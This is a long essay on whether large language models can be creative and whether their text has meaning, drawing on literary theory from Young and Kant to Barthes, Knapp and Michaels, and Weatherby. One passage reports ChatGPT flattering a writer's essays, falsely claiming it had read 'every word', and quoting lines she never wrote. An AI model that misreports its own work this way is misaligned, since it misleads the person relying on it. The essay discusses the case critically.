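The American magazine *n+1* published a combative essay against AI writing in September 2025. The essay, which also appeared in Truthdig as *Large Language Muddle*, borrows Karl Marx's phrase "dead labor", meaning the past work that goes into a machine. For a language model, that work includes all the writing in the training text, and the profits go to the companies that own the models.

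The essay urges editors to refuse AI text, teachers to consider in-class writing, and unions to seek terms like those Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023, which bar studios from replacing writers with AI or requiring them to use it. It also tells readers bluntly that "you should feel bad for using AI".

The novelists in the Cambridge survey, which ended in May 2025, had similar worries. Among them, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example through lost freelance work, and 85% expected it to do so in future. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. These are the novelists' own estimates. British authors' incomes were already low, with a median of £7,000 in 2022.

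The threat to writers' income doesn't depend on whether an LLM is creative. If anything, it grows as the machine's writing improves, but bad writing can also displace good writing if it is cheap enough. The novelist Tracy Chevalier expects readers to buy cheap AI novels just as they buy machine-made jumpers, even though hand-knitted ones exist. The *n+1* writers can therefore say without contradiction that machine prose is worthless and that it threatens their livelihood.

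The complaint about consent is also separate from Chiang's argument about choices. In the survey, 59% of novelists said they knew that companies had used their work to train LLMs without permission or payment. If a university trained a model only on books whose authors had agreed and received a fair fee, then gave the model away, that complaint would disappear, but Chiang's argument would still apply.

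Chiang makes this distinction himself. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he lists environmental destruction, labour exploitation and the theft of intellectual property as reasons for caution. He then says students should avoid AI even if someone "magically resolved" all of these, because having ChatGPT write an essay is like taking a forklift into the weight room. This last objection would apply even if machines were creative, because the student needs the exercise of writing the essay.

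The poet and critic Chiasson (2026) describes in *Against AI* how he has to protect the thinking that produces his sentences from Google's offer to "Help Me Write".

Writers disagree about how far to compromise on AI. In October 2026 Britain's Society of Authors helped launch a charter on the ethical use of generative AI, then withdrew about a week later after its members objected, Dancey-Downs reports. In China, more than 1,200 people joined a campaign by web novelists against AI "article spinning", which means using AI to break down another writer's plot and reword it (Ji, 2026, *Chinese web writers stand up against AI plagiarism to protect originality*). Someone could join that campaign and still think LLMs are creative, because the people doing the spinning are choosing to copy.

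In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), the literary scholar Seth Perlow disputes the complaint that models are trained on writers' work without consent. He asks how training on copyrighted books differs in principle from reading a few books in a library and leaving with the knowledge in them. He also finds it odd that many on the American left once mocked record companies for suing the file-sharing service Napster but now cheer on similar lawsuits.

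They may be inconsistent in changing sides, but they could have been wrong about Napster. No library reader can imitate a chosen novelist as quickly and cheaply as the fine-tuned models in the MFA experiment did. That difference matters to the novelist's income, but not to whether the words are creative.

### Is the hostility a reflex?

Perlow mainly criticizes the defensive attitude behind many of these complaints. His essay in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, opens with his poet friends on social media, who now concede that LLMs can write poems on demand but insist that the poems lack true poetry's "style, its emotion, its creativity, or something". Perlow thinks "we should question this reflex". He suggests that people value the arts partly because they seem to resist calculation, so a program that produces poems by calculation threatens the value of poets' work.

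This explains why the friends might want to deny that machine poems are any good, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Although it is fair to criticize their vagueness, people who can tell good poems from bad ones often can't explain how. Perlow comes close to admitting this later in the essay, when he concedes that scholars should join his friends in trying to say what makes good art good, as long as they avoid "politically backward ideas about the human, the creative, the authentic". That condition rules out some answers on political grounds before anyone has checked whether they are true.

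Enthusiasm can also be a reflex, as a story that OpenAI released in March 2025 shows. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked a new model for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" (Project Narrative, 2025). Metafiction is fiction about its own making. *The Guardian* published the result as "A Machine-Shaped Hand". Its narrator is an LLM that imitates a woman's dead lover for her, then admits that it made up both of them to satisfy the prompt. "My missing is mimicry," it says. "Does that diminish yours?"

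Winterson called the story "beautiful and moving" and praised "its understanding of its lack of understanding". Other novelists were divided. The Express Tribune reports that Kamila Shamsie had expected to be terrified when a story this good appeared, while Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness" in it. A critic in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* complained that Winterson barely discusses the story and seems to love the idea of loving it.

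Rachele Dini, a literary scholar whose university put her job at risk in the same month, tested Winterson's praise in *Literature Is Not a Vibe* (2025). She gave ChatGPT-4o the same prompt ten times and got similar stories. In one, a woman asks an LLM to impersonate her dead lover. In others, a linguist builds one to mimic her dead wife, and a theorist trains one to speak like her dead son. The LLM narrates eight of the ten. When Dini demanded something "REALLY DIFFERENT", ChatGPT wrote about an LLM that fails to finish a story about grief and AI because its user has died.

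Dini used a different model from Altman's. The prompt also required AI and grief, so ten students given the same instructions would have produced some overlap too, but they probably wouldn't have made the machine the narrator eight times. The confession of mimicry that moved Winterson seems less insightful when nearly every attempt produces something similar. This repetition doesn't make the single story worse to read, though, and Winterson was judging only that story, whereas Dini was judging a system that produces such stories.

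Dini spends much of her essay arguing that the story is propaganda, because it invites sympathy for a machine and distracts from the workers and writers whom the company harms. She also links it to cuts in literature departments, which leave fewer people able to judge such stories. Calling the story propaganda doesn't show whether the machine is creative, since a human publicist could have written equally effective propaganda.

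In The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, Oliver says that several critics of AI who argued with him had used only out-of-date models or none at all, although they would never give an opinion of a book they hadn't read. He thinks they are reacting to other people's reactions, which is ironic because they accuse AI of saying only second-hand things.

That is a good reason to distrust their claims about how the writing reads. But it doesn't answer Chiang, who could make his argument about choices without having used the latest model. Oliver's complaint can't apply to everyone either, since a third of the novelists in the survey used AI. Oliver also criticises people on the other side who don't read poetry but announce that AI can write it well.

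Oliver's own practice is better than either. He asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, for four lines in slant rhyme, where the sounds nearly match, as in "shape" and "keep". It gave exact rhymes instead, pairing "air" with "impair" and "shape" with "reshape", and it still failed after he made it define the term. He had said in advance what would count as success, anyone can check the result, and many human poets could have done the task. The test is also easy to repeat on newer models, which matters because the failure of a model from early 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

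### Moving the goalposts

People who think LLMs are creative often accuse their critics of changing their standards once machines meet them. Perlow's friends, for example, stopped denying that machines could write poems and started denying that the poems were true poetry. Several of the MFA writers also began to emphasize the experience of writing just after learning that they had preferred machine excerpts.

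Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, uses the term remainder humanism for the habit of defining the human as whatever machines cannot yet do. *Remainder Humanism & Language Machines*, an episode of the podcast Women talkin' 'bout AI, argues that each time a machine catches up, we redraw the line and call what is left the remainder. Manley, who interviewed Weatherby about his 2025 book *Language Machines*, notes that Weatherby finds this mistake in rival camps, including among critics of AI as different as the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky. Weatherby objects to the inconsistency, and he also thinks the contest between human and machine is the wrong way to study either.

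The *n+1* writers, who want to smash machine literature, make almost the same complaint about their allies. They describe a run of magazine essays in which the author tries a chatbot, is impressed, and then falls back on praising human imperfection. Hua Hsu, for example, wrote in *The New Yorker* that "it is risk, doubt, and failure that make us human". The *n+1* writers ask, "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" They prefer to attack the machine as weak and crude, which at least can be tested. But they also predicted that the technology's improvement would stall, and a year later an LLM proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

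The obvious reply to the charge is that revising a criterion after a counterexample is ordinary reasoning. According to an ancient story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic then brought a plucked chicken to Plato's school, and "with broad nails" was added to the definition.

Some older criteria for creativity were only signs of it. Fluent verse, for example, used to be good evidence of a skilled person at work because nothing else could produce it. Now that a program can, it is weaker evidence, and a critic who says so may not have changed their idea of creativity.

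The chicken is an easy case, though, because everyone already agreed that it wasn't human. Whether an LLM can be creative is still in dispute, so nobody can revise the definition of creativity on the ground that an LLM obviously isn't creative. A critic who adds a requirement needs a reason that doesn't mention machines. Two questions help to show whether the critic has one.

One test of whether a criterion was devised to exclude machines is whether anyone stated it before machines met the previous one. Gaut gave his example of an accidental painting in 2010 and Kulka defined kitsch in 1996, so neither was trying to exclude chatbots. Runco's requirement of intention does less well on this test, because he left it out of the standard definition in 2012 and added it once programs could satisfy that definition.

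A criterion that people stated only after chatbots appeared may still be right. People rarely write down assumptions they have never had reason to doubt, and before chatbots hardly anyone needed to say that a poet must be alive. The timing is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but not to reject it.

Critics should also be willing to apply their criteria to people. The charge of kitsch meets this test, because anyone who makes it against GPT-4o can make it against many human novels. So does Chiang's view that authorship depends on making the choices, since he would deny authorship to a person who put their name to someone else's book but grant it to a human hack. But a critic who dismisses an LLM's poem as a mere recombination of earlier poems should say the same of most sonnets, and one who makes an exception for the human sonnets must be objecting to something other than recombination.

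The appeal to imperfection does badly on both counts, because it became popular after chatbots began to write well and it excludes no human being. It may not even exclude machines, which make plenty of mistakes, such as the one that gave Sorrentino his character Lance.

All human writers are mortal, so human examples cannot show whether a writer needs to be. Anyone who makes mortality a requirement has to explain what it contributes to a poem, and whether readers could find that contribution in the words.

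Enthusiasts also change the standard by which they judge machine writing. Oliver describes a machine-written version of *Paradise Lost* that people shared on Twitter, which he thought was a patchwork of clichés. The person who posted it said the point was that the progress was incredible, not that the poem was as good as Milton's.

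## Can a text mean something if no author meant it?

Critics who call an LLM's story kitsch still read it as a story, but some literary scholars deny that it has any meaning. They are intentionalists, who hold that a text means what its author meant, so a text without an author means nothing. If they are right, an LLM's sonnet is not a poem at all. The dispute is much older than chatbots, and it is awkward for literary scholars because many of them learned as students to interpret texts without relying on the author's intentions.

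### A poem on the beach

The American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels published the best-known argument for intentionalism, "Against Theory", in the journal *Critical Inquiry* in 1982. They imagine that you are walking along a beach and find marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of William Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", a short poem about a woman who has died. You can understand the stanza without thinking about who wrote it, so the words seem to have a meaning of their own.

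Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. You now need an explanation, and Knapp and Michaels think there are only two kinds. Either somebody wrote the lines, such as Wordsworth's ghost or a sea that is alive, or the marks are an accident of erosion. If you settle on erosion, they argue, you will stop believing that you have found a poem, because the marks "merely seem to resemble words".

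Knapp and Michaels then imagine a small submarine surfacing offshore, and people in white lab coats climbing out and shouting that it worked. You would go back to thinking that the marks were words, because you had found an author, not because you had a new theory of language.

Many critics treat an author's intention and a text's meaning as separate, and argue about how far one is a guide to the other. Knapp and Michaels think they are the same thing, so interpreting a text always means looking for its author's intention. They concluded that the dispute made no practical difference. Bewes, in *What if?*, a reply to Michaels, recalls their remark that "it doesn't matter who wins" and wonders why Michaels has kept returning to the subject for four decades.

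One answer is that the question matters more now. In 1982 hardly anyone came across fluent text that nobody had meant, but now anyone with a phone can generate it in seconds. *Critical Inquiry* called its June 2023 online forum about chatbots *Again Theory*.

Siraganian's *Against Theory, now with bots!* quotes Knapp and Michaels's question "Can computers speak?" and their answer that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". They left that issue open. Intentionalism therefore shows that an LLM's poem is meaningless only if LLMs have no intentions, which is as hard to establish here as in the argument that creativity requires intention.

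### Siri and the peace sign

Siraganian thinks the answer for current computers is still no. She wrote the essay a year or more before ChatGPT appeared, and her examples are voice assistants such as Siri. She criticizes *Robotica* (2018), in which the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue that the American constitution's protection of free speech should cover what such programs produce. They borrow from the reader-response criticism of the 1970s, which held that readers make a text's meaning. In their version of the beach, someone finds a peace symbol in the sand at a time of political unrest, and it turns out that the tides made it. Collins and Skover think this makes no difference, because the symbol means something to the person who finds it.

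Siraganian replies that the new example is easier to accept only because a peace symbol needs no grammar. People mistake accidents for messages, and messages for accidents, but the mistake doesn't change what the marks are. She adds that the theory has absurd results. If a program produced random words from extinct languages, and the average person found the output valuable, Collins and Skover would presumably have to call it protected speech.

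This is a good objection to letting the reader decide what counts as language. But it doesn't follow that the author decides, because the conventions of the language could decide instead. Wordsworth's stanza follows the conventions of English, whereas a random string of words from dead languages has no meaning under any language's conventions, however much a listener enjoys it.

Stanley Fish, once a leading reader-response critic, later sided with the intentionalists. He gives the example of erosion carving the word "help" into a rock, and says that once you know the cause, you lose all interest in interpreting the marks. That is probably true, but a simpler reason is that nobody needs rescuing. Someone who found a good poem on the rock might well go on reading, even knowing that erosion had carved it.

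The literary scholar Toril Moi, who draws on Wittgenstein, objects that we recognise the words in the sand at once. She wonders how she could turn them back into mere marks, except by "a willed forgetting" of what she has read. Siraganian answers that anyone who reads the marks has already taken them as intentional, whatever they believe they are doing. Michaels still holds this view, and says in his *Reply to Suther and Bewes* that you saw the marks as a poem because you saw in them the act of writing.

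That may well describe how people read, and it would explain why chatbots seem like people. But as a reply to Moi, it conflicts with Siraganian's main principle that what goes on in a reader's head does not settle whether marks have meaning. By that principle, the fact that readers imagine a writer does not show that the words need one.

N. Katherine Hayles goes further than Moi. In 2019 she argued, with some caveats, that computers themselves "are capable of meaning-making practices", because a sign creates possibilities of meaning for whatever processes it. Siraganian objects that this turns the sign into an agent. Moi's position avoids this problem, because one can think the words in the sand are words without attributing agency to the sea.

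Bewes argues against intentionalism on different grounds, saying that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but do not determine it. His example is Toni Morrison, who in *Playing in the Dark* finds the history of African Americans in fiction by white writers such as Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whether or not they meant to put it there. This is a strong case against equating meaning with intention, but it helps less with LLMs, because Cather and Hemingway did mean something by their words, and Morrison was finding further meaning in them.

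### Bats, boots and the capital of Spain

Comparing an LLM to waves that leave a stanza of Wordsworth on a beach is misleading in one respect. The waves' stanza would be a coincidence, because nothing connects the shapes in the sand with the way English speakers use those words. An LLM produces "heals" after "Sleep" because people have written about sleep and healing, so its words are not an accident, even if nobody intends them.

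Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this connection is not enough. They begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She might mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and which one seems to depend on what she has in mind. Now suppose she believes it is the animal, while everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Yet most people would say that her statement was false, so her intention seems to fix what she said even when all the evidence available to her listeners suggests otherwise.

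Pronouns and many adjectives raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if the comparison is with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if an LLM wrote one of these sentences, there would be no fact about what it had said.

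Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to every word. Marks have meaning only by convention, and conventions vary. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so a speaker's intention has to determine which kind of English the sentence belongs to. They accept that people can learn true things from an LLM's text, but they think the text only appears to have meaning.

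The extension to LLMs is the weak step. If an LLM's story goes on to describe the bat folding its wings, readers will know that the bat is an animal, and if the story is set in Leeds, they will take the boot to be part of a car. Sita's mistake shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but it doesn't show that context can't settle what a word means when there is no intention to override it.

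Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that chatbots' words have meaning, without claiming that chatbots have minds. "Meaning is a low bar," they write. If Claude answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. Whether Claude means anything by it is a separate and harder question. Stone and Stojnić point out that even people sometimes say something other than what they have in mind.

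Some argue that we couldn't criticise chatbots properly if their words meant nothing. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. If its words were as meaningless as marks left by erosion, they couldn't be false. To call them false or flattering, or to call a quotation fabricated, we have to take the words in their ordinary sense.

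An intentionalist can consistently answer that we are judging what the sentences would have meant if a person had written them. But this hypothetical meaning then does everything that meaning ordinarily does, including explaining how ChatGPT misled Guinzburg, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call it "meaning".

Critics have long disagreed about the end of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal", where the dead woman is "rolled round" with rocks, stones and trees. Some find horror in it, because she has become an object, and others find comfort, because she has become part of nature. Both readings fit the words, so linguistic convention doesn't settle which is right, but we can look for evidence in what else Wordsworth wrote and believed. If an LLM wrote a similarly ambiguous poem, there would be no such evidence to consult. That would be a loss to readers who think such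 questions have a right answer, but others would be happy to keep both interpretations.

### Doing without the author

The second kind of reader has the support of a respected theoretical tradition that goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. He distinguished *langue*, the system that speakers of a language share, from *parole*, what a particular person says or writes on one occasion. Saussure analysed a sign into a signifier, which is its sound or written form, and a signified, which is the concept. He thought the value of a sign depends on the other signs in the language. French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat, whereas "sheep" covers only the animal because English also has "mutton".

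In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes wrote that "it is language which speaks, not the author". He described a text as a space in which "a variety of writings, none of them original, blend and clash". Michel Foucault similarly treated the idea of a single, unified speaker behind a body of writing as an illusion and studied the rules that determine what kind of person can say what. These ideas dominated many university literature departments in the 1980s.

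Barthes was describing human writing, but most people would now take his sentence for a description of an LLM. Ted Underwood, a professor of English and information sciences, thinks this is no coincidence. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), he imagines a graduate student who dozes off in 1982, wakes forty years later and concludes from LLMs that cultural theory has won. Computer scientists had mostly thought of intelligence as belonging to an individual. LLMs instead imitate a large body of writing by many people, and they work much better than researchers had expected from theories of individual intelligence.

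Underwood had already pointed out in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021) that historians find meaning in many things that no single person intended, including folktale motifs, nursery rhymes and ruins. He also gives an example from the early days of image generation, when people who used CLIP, an OpenAI program that matches pictures with text, found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request produced pictures in a consistent, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and many of the pictures in CLIP's training data had its name in their captions. The many people who wrote those captions had given the phrase a meaning for CLIP, unrelated to the dictionary meaning of "unreal", without setting out to do so.

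The example shows that patterns of use can give words a function that nobody planned. It is less clear that the success of LLMs refutes the idea that meaning comes from intention. An LLM learns from sentences that people wrote because they had something to say. Perhaps their intentions left patterns in the text that are regular enough for a program to extend without having any intentions itself. An intentionalist could accept this and still argue that any meaning in the program's output derives from what those people meant.

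### The parrot paper and its unexpected friends

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They define meaning as something that passes between individuals and is based on communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across to a listener. People who use language also form a picture of each other's state of mind. According to the paper, an LLM has no such intent and forms no such picture. It only stitches together sequences of words from its training data, so any meaning that readers find in the result is an illusion.

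Some people who used chatbots found this unsatisfying. *Who Speaks Here?*, an essay in Washington University's magazine *The Common Reader*, describes its writer's struggle over whether to say that a program given an assignment had analysed a poem badly or had produced text that looked like a bad analysis.

Underwood sees a "beautiful irony" in how humanities scholars reacted to the paper. A generation who had studied Foucault defended an account of meaning based on individual intention, opposing "a theory of language that their own disciplines invented" just as computer scientists were reluctantly coming to accept it. The philosopher David Gunkel makes a similar charge in *Deconstruction to the Rescue*. He argues that the complaint that LLMs don't understand what they say relies on a picture of language, with a mind fully present behind the words, that poststructuralists such as Jacques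 Derrida had already taken apart.

The charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone who teaches "The Death of the Author" but dismisses a chatbot's poem because it has no author. It is less fair to scholars who welcomed the paper for its arguments about biased training data and the social risks of large models, because they can accept those arguments without accepting the paper's definition of meaning. Underwood shares several of those worries.

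Underwood considers whether "Against Theory" undermines his account, since Knapp and Michaels were also humanities scholars and tied meaning to intention. He argues that they are closer to Barthes than to Bender and her colleagues, who think that words come first and an intention then has to give them meaning. Knapp and Michaels see no such gap between words and intention. Underwood is right about the structure of the theories, but this makes little difference for LLMs. If a program has no intentions, Knapp and Michaels and the parrot paper agree that its text is meaningless, whereas Barthes's view allows it to have meaning.

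Underwood also admits that LLMs do not fit Barthes perfectly. ChatGPT was more useful than GPT-3, which only continued text, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to distinguish its own words from the user's and to treat a prompt as an instruction from somebody else. Foucault had argued that a culture uses an author's name to group texts and guide how people read them, a role he called the author-function. Underwood thinks OpenAI had to rebuild something like it.

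### Poetry without poems

Leif Weatherby, the scholar who attacks remainder humanism, develops these ideas into a theory that separates language from thought in his 2025 book *Language Machines*. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) that most theories of meaning allow words to refer to other words, but assume that some must eventually refer to things in the world. Weatherby thinks LLMs should make us stop giving reference priority, because they produce recognisable language even though their tokens relate only to other tokens. He concludes that language is first a system for generating more language, and only afterwards a means of communicating or describing.

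Kirschenbaum (2025), reviewing *Language Machines*, says the book's central idea is a deep similarity between the transformer and theories of language like Saussure's. In both, an element gets its value from its relations to the others, and communicative intent becomes a "second order property" of language. Kirschenbaum illustrates this by swearing at the start of one paragraph and asking in the next whether readers were really only trying to grasp what he intended. Presumably they weren't, since a swear word has an effect before anyone thinks about its purpose. But the joke also depends on readers knowing that he swore deliberately. If a software fault had put the word there, it might still have startled them, but it wouldn't have been a joke.

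Critics object that LLMs don't understand what they write. Weatherby replies that computers don't understand computation either, but they do it. This reply works if writing is like calculating, where only the result matters, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it is.

Weatherby distinguishes poetry from a poem. By "poetry" he means language in new forms, in which words respond to one another more than to the world. An LLM can produce that because it has stored how words go together across an enormous range of writing. But a poem "unites poetry with an intention". In Henry Farrell's summary, a model can write nothing but poetry, and only a person can write a poem. Someone who denies that an LLM is a poet can therefore agree with Weatherby, as long as they accept that its language is real language.

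Weatherby also uses his theory to explain a mistake by an LLM. The model correctly summarised *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous book by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, but when it summarised a colleague's much less famous book about Adorno and mathematics, it kept describing mathematics as "socially constructed", which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby guesses that so few people have written about Adorno and mathematics together that the prompt drew in neighbouring text, including far-right conspiracy theories that accuse Adorno's school of relativism. We can therefore learn from the mistake about the culture that produced the training text. The mistake is also a reason to keep the idea of reference, because we can recognise it only by checking the summary against something outside it, the book itself.

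Kirschenbaum notes that Weatherby's book does not discuss aphasia, a loss of language that can follow a stroke. Some people with aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, while others hardly speak but seem to think clearly, so these cases might show how far language and thought are separate in humans. He adds that the book's examples are all in English and German.

A reader who commented on Henry Farrell's article raised a more basic objection. He had studied at Bologna when Umberto Eco, the novelist and theorist of signs, worked there. He recalled that structuralists had tried to explain meaning without anyone's state of mind, but gave up because even very simple sentences required the reader to guess what somebody was trying to say. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point with the bat. The structuralists, however, had no program that could use thousands of words of context to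 make the guess.

According to Henry Farrell, Weatherby also infers that LLMs cannot have goals because languages cannot have them. This inference is weak because developers train LLMs to model language and then reward them for particular results, such as correct answers, a kind of training that languages do not undergo.

### The desire to say

Lauren Goodlad, a professor of English at Rutgers University, sees the same inconsistency as Underwood but recommends the opposite solution. In University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), an interview about one of her essays, she says that some literary critics hold unthinkingly to a "legacy poststructuralism" that most haven't seriously engaged with since graduate school. They learned from it to think of language as text and to leave what people do with language to other departments. It has also made them squeamish about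 the obvious fact that people usually speak or write because they have something to say. Yet they urge their students to care about the process of writing. Goodlad concludes that they are right to do so and should correct the theory.

She does this using the theorists' own ideas, arguing that LLMs train on what Saussure called signifiers but not on signs, because a sign also needs its signified. She wants critics to turn from *langue* to *parole*, the use of language by particular people, and says that Derrida, Mikhail Bakhtin and Fredric Jameson were trying to do this decades ago. She prefers Derrida's use of *vouloir dire*, French for "to mean" and literally "to want to say", to the word "intention".

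Goodlad opens *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* with Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, as he is about to start a diary, a crime in his country that could get him killed. The example shows what she means by treating language as action. An LLM could produce Winston's diary word for word, but it would not have defied anyone. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, likewise argues that the meaning LLMs calculate can look the same as ours on the surface but exists in our world in a fundamentally different way.

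This argument is persuasive about what is missing, and it explains why a diary matters to us as more than a sequence of sentences. The claim about signifiers is easier to dispute. If the value of "sheep" depends partly on its contrast with "mutton", a program can learn part of that value from text, by finding that sheep graze and that people roast mutton. The program has never seen a sheep, but for Saussure a signified is a concept, not the animal itself, and whether LLMs have concepts is disputed.

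Goodlad's point about teaching doesn't settle what a machine's text means either. Students need to write to find out what they want to say, and that would be true even if every sentence a chatbot wrote were meaningful.

Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, worries that critics who attend only to how companies build and run the models will overlook the writing itself. LLM text is now part of how people communicate, and readers interpret it much as they do any other text. One can accept this and still refuse, as Goodlad does, to say that the LLM is communicating.

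### Meaning without creativity, and creativity without meaning

A text can be meaningful without its producer being creative. On Stone and Stojnić's view, when a phone announces that rain is likely at four o'clock, the sentence means just what it would if a neighbour said it, yet nobody thinks the phone is creative. Their argument that chatbots' language is meaningful therefore doesn't support the claim that chatbots are creative, since even the dullest sentence is meaningful in the same way. Having an intention isn't enough for creativity either, because people routinely mean what they say without being creative.

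Something could also be creative without meaning anything. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol was new and effective, but it didn't mean anything, and neither does a melody or a carpet pattern. An intentionalist about language could consistently call a machine creative in fields like these. Poems are harder, because most of what people value in a poem depends on understanding it. If an LLM's poem had no meaning, it could be valuable only as sound, like a song in a language the listener doesn't know.

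Proofs make that conclusion difficult to accept. If nothing an LLM writes has meaning, then the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 proves nothing, although a computer checked its steps in Lean. It seems much better to say that Lean's designers fixed what its symbols stand for, and that a proof which follows the rules has that meaning whoever or whatever produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this for Lean, where nothing is ambiguous in the way that "bat" is, and still deny it for English. But they would then have granted that a text can mean something its producer didn't mean, and the remaining question would be how much ambiguity a text can contain before it stops meaning anything.

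In a doctoral thesis on AI-generated poetry, Power concludes that poems by people and by machines are alike as texts and differ only in that people write theirs with an intention. If so, nobody could find the difference by reading more closely, because it would be a fact about how the poem was written, so a critic would be wrong to use it as evidence that the lines were bad.

A person can also supply an intention after the words exist. W. H. Auden wrote that "the poets have names for the sea", and a copying mistake turned "poets" into "ports". Auden thought the mistake was better than his own idea and kept it. Nobody had meant "ports" when it first appeared, but Auden meant it from then on. Christopher Sorrentino did something similar when GPT-2 produced a stray character called Lance and he made room for him in his story.

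Even a strict intentionalist can therefore accept that a poem means something if an LLM wrote the words and a person chose to stand by them. The meaning is then the person's, but that doesn't settle who was creative. Auden deserves the credit for "ports", because copying mistakes don't tend to improve poems and it took a poet to notice one that did. An LLM's suggestions do have some tendency to improve a poem, and if Auden had asked an LLM for another line about the sea, he might have got several worth keeping.

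## Which assumptions about intellect and originality decide the verdict?

Two people can agree about every word of an LLM's poem, and about how the program wrote it, and still disagree about whether it is creative, often because they started with different ideas of originality or intellect. The independent researcher Vincent Carchidi, in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, complains that LLMs have mostly "provided fodder for the views" that authors already held. Some of those views are centuries old, and their first defenders were thinking about Homer, bees and clockwork.

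### Originals that grow

In *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), the English poet Edward Young compares an original work to a plant. It rises from the writer's genius, so "it grows, it is not made". He likens an imitation to a manufactured article, which skill and labour put together "out of pre-existent materials not their own". Dózsai notes in *Novelties or "Common Maxims"* that the essay significantly influenced the Romantic movement in England, Germany and France.

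Critics who object that an LLM can only rearrange other people's words are using Young's idea of originality. He reserved the title of author for someone who "thinks, and composes", and complained that many others, however learned, "only read, and write", which is a fair description of an LLM.

But Edward Young was describing people when he asked, "Born Originals, how comes it to pass that we die Copies?" He blamed too much admiration for the classics, which made writers so alike that "a hundred books, at bottom, are but One". Researchers now make much the same complaint about LLMs. Young expected most writers to remain imitators, and he counted Alexander Pope, the most celebrated English poet of the previous generation, among them. He thought Pope's translation of Homer, however good, differed from an original as the moon does from the sun.

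Young wanted writers to let Homer feed their minds while they read, then shut him out while they write. He also asked whether you imitate Homer if you write just as you would have written had Homer never lived. We can't rerun a novelist's life to check whether she would have written the same way without a particular author, but developers could roughly check this for an LLM by leaving that author, and everyone the author influenced, out of the training text. A model fine-tuned on one novelist's books to sound like that novelist would clearly fail this test.

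Young also admitted that most of the Latin classics were imitations, and that they pass for originals because the Greek works behind them are lost. He called them "accidental Originals". This is awkward for his standard, because it means that whether a text seems original depends partly on which earlier texts its readers know.

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant defined genius as an inborn talent that "gives the rule to art". He thought a genius follows no rule that anyone could have stated beforehand, makes work that others take as a model, and cannot explain where the ideas came from. He regarded genius as the complete opposite of imitation, and thought that "learning is nothing but imitation".

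LLMs fit parts of Kant's definition of genius surprisingly well. GPT-4's failure to explain its own rhyme scheme would not count against it, because Kant thought Homer couldn't have explained his ideas either. No engineer wrote down rules for composing sonnets, either. But LLMs learned everything they can do from examples, and Kant refused to call any learned ability genius, however great it was.

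Kant refused to call Isaac Newton a genius for a related reason. Newton could show other people every step from elementary geometry to his greatest discoveries, so they could learn it all, whereas nobody can learn to write great poetry by studying its rules. By this standard, neither the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture nor any proof by a human being shows genius. People who now concede that LLMs are creative in mathematics, but not in poetry, are making a distinction close to Kant's. They should be slightly worried that it puts Newton in the same group as LLMs.

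Kant also held that art requires a free act guided by reason, which would separately exclude LLMs. He says we call a honeycomb a work of art only by analogy, because the bees did not deliberate. This requirement resembles the later intentional agency condition. It is independent of originality, since a free and rational person can copy out someone else's poem.

### The poet's mind as a catalyst

In *Tradition and the Individual Talent*, the poet T. S. Eliot (1919) criticized the habit of praising poets for whatever makes them least like anyone else. He thought the most individual parts of a poet's work may be those where the influence of dead poets is strongest.

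T. S. Eliot compared the poet's mind to a strip of platinum in a chamber of oxygen and sulphur dioxide. The gases form an acid only if the platinum is there, but the acid contains no platinum, and the platinum does not change. The poet's mind, he wrote, is "a receptacle for seizing and storing up numberless feelings, phrases, images", which stay there until they can combine into something new.

This account is much more favorable to LLMs. A model's weights don't change when it writes a poem, so it resembles the platinum more closely than any poet does. Eliot also has an answer to critics who say an LLM has no life to write from. He thought emotions a poet has never felt will serve as well as familiar ones, and that the better the artist, the greater the separation between "the man who suffers and the mind which creates".

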